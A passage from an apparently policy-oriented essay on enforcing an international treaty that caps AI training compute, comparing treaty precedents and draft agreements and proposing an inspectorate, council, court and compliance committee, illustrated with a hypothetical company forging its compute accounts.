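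The Montreal Protocol's committee is the gentlest of these bodies, and states can report themselves to it. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop making ozone-destroying chemicals on time. The parties restricted its exports, donors paid to close the factories, and production ended in 2000. The committee is weaker at finding facts. In 2018 independent scientists measuring the air, rather than the committee, discovered that somebody was releasing a banned chemical, and others later traced much of it to eastern China.

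World Trade Organization rulings were hard for a losing government to block until the United States disabled the appeal body by refusing to approve new members. By December 2019 the body had too few members to hear a case, so a losing state could appeal a ruling and leave it unresolved. Drafters of an AI agreement should assume that a powerful state will try to disable its enforcement body in the same way.

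The Inter-American Court supervises compliance with its own judgments, so the judges who ordered a remedy can explain what they meant. If a state still refuses to comply, the court can report the state to the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, which seldom does much in response.

### What the drafts for AI provide

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group. Its researchers expect superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for any above 10^22. Company B's cluster would reach the lower limit in about 35 seconds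 and the higher one in just under an hour, too fast for anyone to step in once a run has started. The draft therefore requires American and Chinese inspectors to be at the data centre and approve the run in writing before it begins.

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its founding members are the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and either country can veto a decision of the technical staff.

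Article XI deals with disputes. Any party can raise a concern about another's compliance by notifying that party, the Council and the head of the technical staff. The accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to help resolve it and request a challenge inspection. The Council must share any relevant information it has. It can tell the technical staff to gather documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. If the Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the "protective actions" described in Article XII.

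Article XI gives no role to any court. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues mention that the chemical weapons treaty, their model, encourages parties to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. They also suggest that the Council's recommendations could go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

The short deadlines are a strength, but they bind only the accused state, and the Council has no deadline for its decision. The consensus rule is a bigger problem. Nothing in the article excludes an accused member from the decision, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. Either could also block a challenge inspection on its own territory, since that needs consensus too. The procedure would work much better against a small accused state, provided that the United States and China agreed on the case.

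Article XII permits force when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits, or is about to. Any party may then act without asking the Council first. Possible measures include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party should first try trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

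The article also requires any force to be necessary and proportionate, to minimise harm to civilians, and never to serve as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The attacking state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it must stop once the threat has gone. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but presumably by consensus again, so a founding member could veto criticism of its own attack.

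Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider using force anyway, and that writing force into the treaty makes the threat clearer and allows the treaty to limit its use. That is a reasonable argument for including limits, but the legal basis for using force is weak. They rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

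One of their precedents is also discouraging. On 12 June 2025 the nuclear agency's board found Iran in breach again. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States followed nine days later. Iran then suspended co-operation with the inspectors, so outsiders knew less about its remaining uranium than before the bombing.

A companion version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, removes the two-power veto. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the danger of superintelligence. The treaty's 15-member council includes the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten members elected by the other parties. Most decisions need only a majority, so eight governments could find against the United States or China. This is fairer, but it is harder to imagine either country signing. The draft also treats any unauthorised run above the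 limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so Company B's run could justify military action even if B only wanted a better chatbot.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes something milder, a conditional treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold as long as government AI safety institutes judged the risk acceptable. The institutes would test each model during development, and auditors would check the company's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to pause the work. Scholefield and colleagues think an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion, but they leave enforcement to the states and propose no court.

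Testing has the major advantage of assessing whether a model is dangerous rather than how many operations it used. But the deepest tests need access that a developer may give only to its own country's institute. State A's institute would then judge Company B, and everyone else would have to trust its result, which would be worthless if State A had ordered the training run.

Two other plans include some form of adjudication. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory, and a mechanism to settle disputes. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Its second phase adds international institutions, including a tribunal, to prevent rivalry between states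 from ending the ban. A tribunal makes sense in this plan because the ban has to outlast most of the governments that sign it.

*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, June 2026) renews the call for a treaty and argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government believed that, enforcement would be fairly easy. The hard cases will be governments that think their own model is safe, and a tribunal can only find that they broke the rule.

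Chinese proposals put more weight on the United Nations. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), whose co-leaders work in Beijing and Cambridge, calls for a UN-centred system and criticises export controls as an obstacle to co-operation. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and an article on Völkerrechtsblog argues that such a body should rest on a treaty and have authority to monitor compliance. Beijing might well accept UN inspectors sooner than a body that punishes states by withholding chips, since that penalty would resemble the American controls it already objects to.

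### Judges, governments or switches

Countries that will never sit on a small council have the most to gain from a court. Judges can apply the same cap to a developer in California and one in the Gulf, and they have to explain any difference in treatment. A government that loses can tell its voters that judges from neutral countries heard its evidence. It may still refuse to comply, but it will find it harder to claim that a rival engineered the decision.

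A political council is attractive because its members control the means of enforcing a decision, such as chip exports, access to large markets and intelligence services, and a court would need their help anyway. If the United States and China agreed that a data centre in a small country had to stop operating, it would probably stop quickly.

A committee that starts by offering help suits an agreement meant to include nearly every country. Most of those countries will have few AI chips and an inexperienced regulator, and they will make honest mistakes. They are more likely to admit these mistakes if the committee first sends an engineer rather than imposing a fine. Scholefield and colleagues also recommend attracting members with trade and a share of AI's benefits. They cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found treaties more effective when they concern trade or finance and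 contain enforcement mechanisms. Help alone is therefore unlikely to be enough.

Rivals may trust none of these bodies. The best answer for them could be technical leverage, which would let each side stop the other's computers without having to win a lawsuit or trust a judge. Scher and colleagues describe several versions. Each side could install switches that permanently disable the other's chip clusters, new chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working, or states could keep important data centres in third countries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar system in which authorities could revoke chips' licences, and chips would shut themselves down on reaching a cap. If a licence lasted a week, Company B could train for at most a week after another government refused to renew it.

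The technology isn't ready, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that international proposals depend on mechanisms, such as on-chip metering and hardware that enforces limits, that do not yet meet the standard governments would need. A working system would also be dangerous, because a government could use it to shut down a rival's hospitals and banks over a trade dispute, or a hacker could do so for money. Both sides would therefore be tempted to keep some chips outside the system.

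The few countries that are home to key AI chip suppliers already have a cruder kind of leverage. They can slow almost anyone else's expansion of computing power, but they can't switch off chips they have already sold. Belfield points out that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each sensitive item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The main reason to combine these approaches is that they suit different breaches. A regulator that miscounted needs help, while a dispute over forged logs needs a judge. If a training run breaches the agreement and will finish in two months, someone needs the power to stop it this week.

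### One possible design

An inspectorate with permanent staff would find the facts. It would keep the chip register, collect weekly accounts, visit data centres and hear from whistleblowers. It could also bring a case without waiting for a government to complain.

A council of seven governments would have only the power to pause a suspicious training run for up to 72 hours. The United States and China would have permanent seats, and the other parties would elect five members. The pause would begin 12 hours after the inspectorate asked for it unless five members objected, and an accused member could not vote. This procedure adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections. The head of the inspectorate could give the order faster, but the large powers would probably accept an order more readily from a council on which they sit. The 12-hour delay is tolerable because B's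 cluster would perform only a little over 1% of the operations the cap allows in that time.

After that, judges would take over. Three duty judges could turn the pause into a 14-day halt, and a panel of seven could extend it after a hearing. The panel would then have to rule on the breach within six months of the extension. Both the state and the company would answer the case. The parties would elect the judges by a two-thirds vote, and judges whose terms had ended would stay until replaced, so that no government could leave seats empty by blocking appointments. The losing side could ask for a rehearing but would have to obey the judgment in the meantime.

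A committee of all the parties, with its own technical secretariat, would supervise how states corrected breaches. Sanctions for missed deadlines would start automatically unless most members objected. The committee would also deal with states that reported themselves. If State A told the inspectorate about a breach within seven days of discovering it, and had not ordered or hidden it, there would be no trial. Instead, the committee would offer technical help and agree on a plan, as the Montreal Protocol's committee does. State B would still have to give up the model and pay.

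The Strasbourg system supplies the later stages of this design. The binding judgment against a state and the power to order interim measures come from the Court. Like its Strasbourg counterpart, the committee uses action plans, separate measures for the immediate wrong and its underlying cause, submissions from outsiders, and a secretariat that drafts the decisions. Compensation for people injured by a model corresponds to just satisfaction. The inspectorate, the council, the penalties on companies and the automatic sanctions must come from elsewhere.

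None of these bodies should decide whether to raise the cap, because an accused state could then try to bargain over the rule during its own case. Finke recommends setting up a separate organisation at the start, which would spend a fixed initial period working out the conditions under which developers could safely exceed the cap.

Negotiators might reasonably choose a different arrangement. An agreement between only the United States and China would not need a council of seven or a committee of 30. The two countries could keep a joint inspectorate, have three experts they both trust settle disputes, and rely on technical leverage once it exists. An agreement with many members but only a chip register might need just the inspectorate and the committee.

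### The example case, day by day

Suppose State A is a medium-sized country that would rather stay in the agreement, and Company B forges its accounts. Neither the inspectorate nor State A's regulator detects the forgeries for the first two months.

| Day since the run began | What happens |
|---|---|
| 40 | B passes the cap of 10^27 operations, and nobody notices |
| 60 | Inspectors repeat a sample of B's declared work, find that it doesn't match the logs, and ask for a pause |
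| 61 | No five council members have objected, so State A's official stops the run at about 1.5 × 10^27 operations |
| 63 | Three duty judges order a 14-day halt |
| 77 | After a hearing, seven judges extend the halt |
| 240 | The judges rule that B broke the cap |
| 243 | The committee meets to examine State A's first steps |
| 254 | Inspectors have sealed one copy of the model and watched B delete the others |
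| 330 | B has paid the tariff |
| 635 | The committee can close the case, after a year of reliable accounts from State A's regulator |

B completes only half of its planned run and can't use the result. It owes a tariff of about $2.6 billion instead of the $10 billion for a finished run, and its deposit covers most of this. State A owes nothing towards the tariff because it was deceived and acted promptly.

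The least certain date is day 240, which gives the judges only 180 days from the inspectorate's request. If State A accepted the inspectors' findings at the hearing on day 77, the case could go straight to the committee, which would save 163 days.

Honest weekly accounts would have prevented the breach, because B's unexplained chip time would have led to a pause before day 40. B would then have had to answer only for failing to register the run.

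### Two ways it could still fail

The design depends on what State A's official does on day 61. If State A is a leading power and has decided to keep the model, the official will do nothing, and B will finish the run 59 days later. By the time of the judgment, B will have been using the model for four months. The other parties can still impose sanctions, but State A may decide it can bear them. The only threat certain to matter to State A is that its main rival will resume training too, and carrying out that threat would end the agreement. Licences built into the chips might solve this problem if State A had accepted them years earlier.

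The other failure could happen even if every state obeyed every order. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall to a third each year, so B could lawfully match the forbidden model a year later. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models is estimated to have cut the operations needed to about a seventh.

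Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Developers could use only approved methods for the larger permitted runs, and inspectors would interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, so inspectors might be able to keep track of most of them. But they admit that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach unnoticed. They also dislike restricting research, and propose it only because they think a cap will fail without it.

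Lowering the cap every year would be less intrusive. To hold capability steady for two years, governments would have to cut the cap from 10^27 to about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips could perform that lower number of operations in less than eleven months.
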